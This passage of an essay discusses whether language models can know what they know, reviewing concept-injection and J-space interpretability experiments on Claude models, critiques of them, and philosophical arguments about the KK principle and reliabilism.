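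At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without a planted concept. In successful trials, it reported detecting something before it wrote anything related to the concept, so it can't have inferred this from its own text. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose right answer was "no", and found that planting a concept did not simply make the model say "yes".

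This is better evidence of self-detection than Betley's, because the model was reporting a temporary state that did not come from its training. But it missed the concept about four times out of five. A vector added from outside may also be easier to notice than an ordinary thought, because it doesn't fit with the rest of the activations. The model might have a general ability to detect that something is unusual, and then name whatever concept is most active. That would be a kind of access to its own states, but much narrower than the ability to tell which facts it knows.

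### A shared workspace

The most extensive evidence about what models can report comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). The paper draws on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it for reasoning, speech and action. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar workspace in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

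They first found the vectors that dispose a model to say particular words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token. In a single prompt, a vector might raise the probability of "France" only because of something peculiar to that prompt. Averaging over many texts leaves the vectors that tend to make the model output "France", now or later. The researchers call these vectors the J-space. About 25 of them are usually active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

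To check that the vectors affect what a model reports, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the vector for soccer was strongly active. When they replaced that vector with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They also took fuller representations of various concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, though the remainder held about 93% of the variation.

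The vectors also affect reasoning that the model never puts into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has an active vector for "spider". When the researchers replaced it with the vector for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

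Their experiment on line lengths fits the distinction between knowledge in a system and knowledge for it well. They had the model continue a passage broken into lines of similar length. It broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of the length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties made no difference. When they asked how long a line was, number vectors appeared and the model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S". The model had the information in each case, but what it was asked to do determined whether the information was available for other uses.

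The model also depends on the J-space much more for some tasks than for others. Removing the ten most active vectors at each position, over many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer most multiple-choice questions. Removing the vectors harmed performance on math problems much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

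### How much did the method build in?

Much of the reaction was about consciousness. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences, and their results are evidence about what it can report and use whether or not it has them.

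In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the method builds in much of what it is claimed to find. It picks out vectors by their effect on what the model will say, so their effect on its output is unsurprising. He thinks reasoning and generalisation naturally go along with that effect. He also points out that the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the output weights directly to earlier layers, finds much of the same structure.

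Hoel is right about the simplest tests of report, where Gurnee and colleagues say they expected some relationship. The objection is weaker against the line-length experiment. Their method of choosing vectors doesn't guarantee that the model can break lines correctly without them, that it needs them to find a number's first letter, or that the "ant" vector will lead to the right number of legs. Still, any method that looks for vectors with a large effect on future words will tend to find vectors that influence many parts of the network, so their wide influence is less surprising than it first appears.

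Hoel also doubts that the structure is general. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space seems to divide the layers sharply into early, middle and late groups, with the workspace in the middle. When someone applied the method to open models, this division was much less clear, though Hoel warns that the analysis was not an exact replication. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, reports similar results for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). His group reproduced the core findings, but the effects on reports were weaker and the middle layers formed several overlapping bands. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of their own mistakes or because the model was less capable.

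Nanda's group found that in the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This suggests a simpler explanation of some of the results. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, replacing "France" with "China" may also partly replace "Paris" with "Beijing", without a second step of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude, where swapping the intermediate step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda suspects the questions his group used were too easy.

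Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, also writing in the commentary, accept that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a single workspace. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms. Whether there is a single workspace matters for global workspace theory but much less for Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction. If a model can state a line's length and also use it to work out a first letter, the length is available to it, whether or not other representations share the same mechanism.

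None of these experiments shows a model reaching Dienes and Perner's highest grade. The model represents that the line has 46 characters, but the experiment gives no evidence that it represents itself as knowing this. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, proposed in their part of the commentary that researchers test whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of what it knows. Gurnee and colleagues have since reported a related result. When a model was told not to think about a concept but did so anyway, "damn" and words for failure appeared in the J-space.

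### Are the reports just more outputs?

Models learn their words for knowing and doubting from what people wrote. People often write "I'm not sure" about obscure subjects, and this must be at least part of why a model writes it too. A sceptic can say that everything a model says about itself is learned from text in this way. But children also learn these words from other people, and we don't conclude that a child who says she isn't sure is only repeating a phrase. For both the child and the model, the question is whether the state being reported helps to cause the report.

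By this standard, some of the reports are better than others. Claude's account of its addition evidently came from what people write about arithmetic, not from how it had added. Dehaene and Naccache compare such mistakes with choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph, and many explained their choice by describing the face they had rejected. A model's statements about where it would refuse to answer are probably more reliable, because the familiarity features affect both what it can recall and whether it declines. Lindsey's planted concepts and the J-space swaps show directly that changing an inner state can change the report.

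A model's report about itself could still have the right cause even if the model has no special access to itself. If a model predicts that it will probably get a question about a minor poet wrong, and bases this on how hard such questions generally are, anyone could make the same prediction. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained other models to make the same predictions from a record of that behaviour. A 70-billion-weight Llama model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted the Llama model's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The Llama model seems to have used information about itself that wasn't in the record. However, the advantage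 disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

The sceptic's explanation therefore fits some self-reports but not all. The best results concern narrow abilities, often after special training, so we have to check each kind of report separately, as psychologists do with people.

### Does knowing require knowing that one knows?

Suppose a model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but can't tell that it knows. Some philosophers would call this impossible. According to the KK principle, which Jaakko Hintikka defended in 1962, anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. If we write $Kp$ for "she knows that $p$", the principle is

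$$Kp \rightarrow KKp.$$

Colin Radford described an apparent counterexample in 1966. A French Canadian named Jean insists that he knows no English history, but when a friend quizzes him, he correctly says that Elizabeth I died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he learned some dates in English history long ago and has forgotten learning them. Many people would say that Jean knew the date without knowing that he knew it, but others say he didn't know it, because he had no confidence in his answer.

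Timothy Williamson's argument against the principle doesn't depend on such judgements. Imagine that Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight, looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall:

1. He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. He knows that he can't judge heights to the inch. So he knows that if the tree is $i + 1$ inches tall, he doesn't know that it isn't $i$ inches tall.
3. Suppose he knows that it isn't $i$ inches tall. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
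4. He can then infer from step 2 that it isn't $i + 1$ inches tall either.
5. Starting from 0 and repeating this 666 times, he would come to know that the tree isn't 666 inches tall. But it is, and nobody can know something false.

Williamson concludes that the principle is false. A defender can object that people don't know the limits of their eyesight so precisely, or that they can lose knowledge over a long chain of inferences. But the argument makes it hard to maintain that people who know something always know that they know it.

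If the principle is false, a network could know facts even if it did badly on every test in this section. Claude Opus 4.1 missed most of the planted concepts, but that is no reason to doubt that it knows where the Eiffel Tower is. Success on these tests also can't establish the first kind of knowledge, because a model could be perfectly calibrated on questions about poets' birthdays and know hardly any of the answers.

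Knowledge might still require something weaker, such as some way to tell reliable beliefs from guesses. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thinks that Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch. A reliabilist can insist that he does know. But if BonJour is right, a network that reliably produced true answers, with nothing to distinguish them from its guesses, might be in Norman's position. A network that tracked how often similar answers turned out to be right would be in a better position, even without a full representation of itself as a knower.

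Self-assessment can matter even to a reliabilist, because it affects which answers a model gives. A travel assistant that is unsure which country Bled Castle is in can look it up before recommending a currency. If it is wrong but 95% confident, it probably won't use the search tool that would have corrected it.
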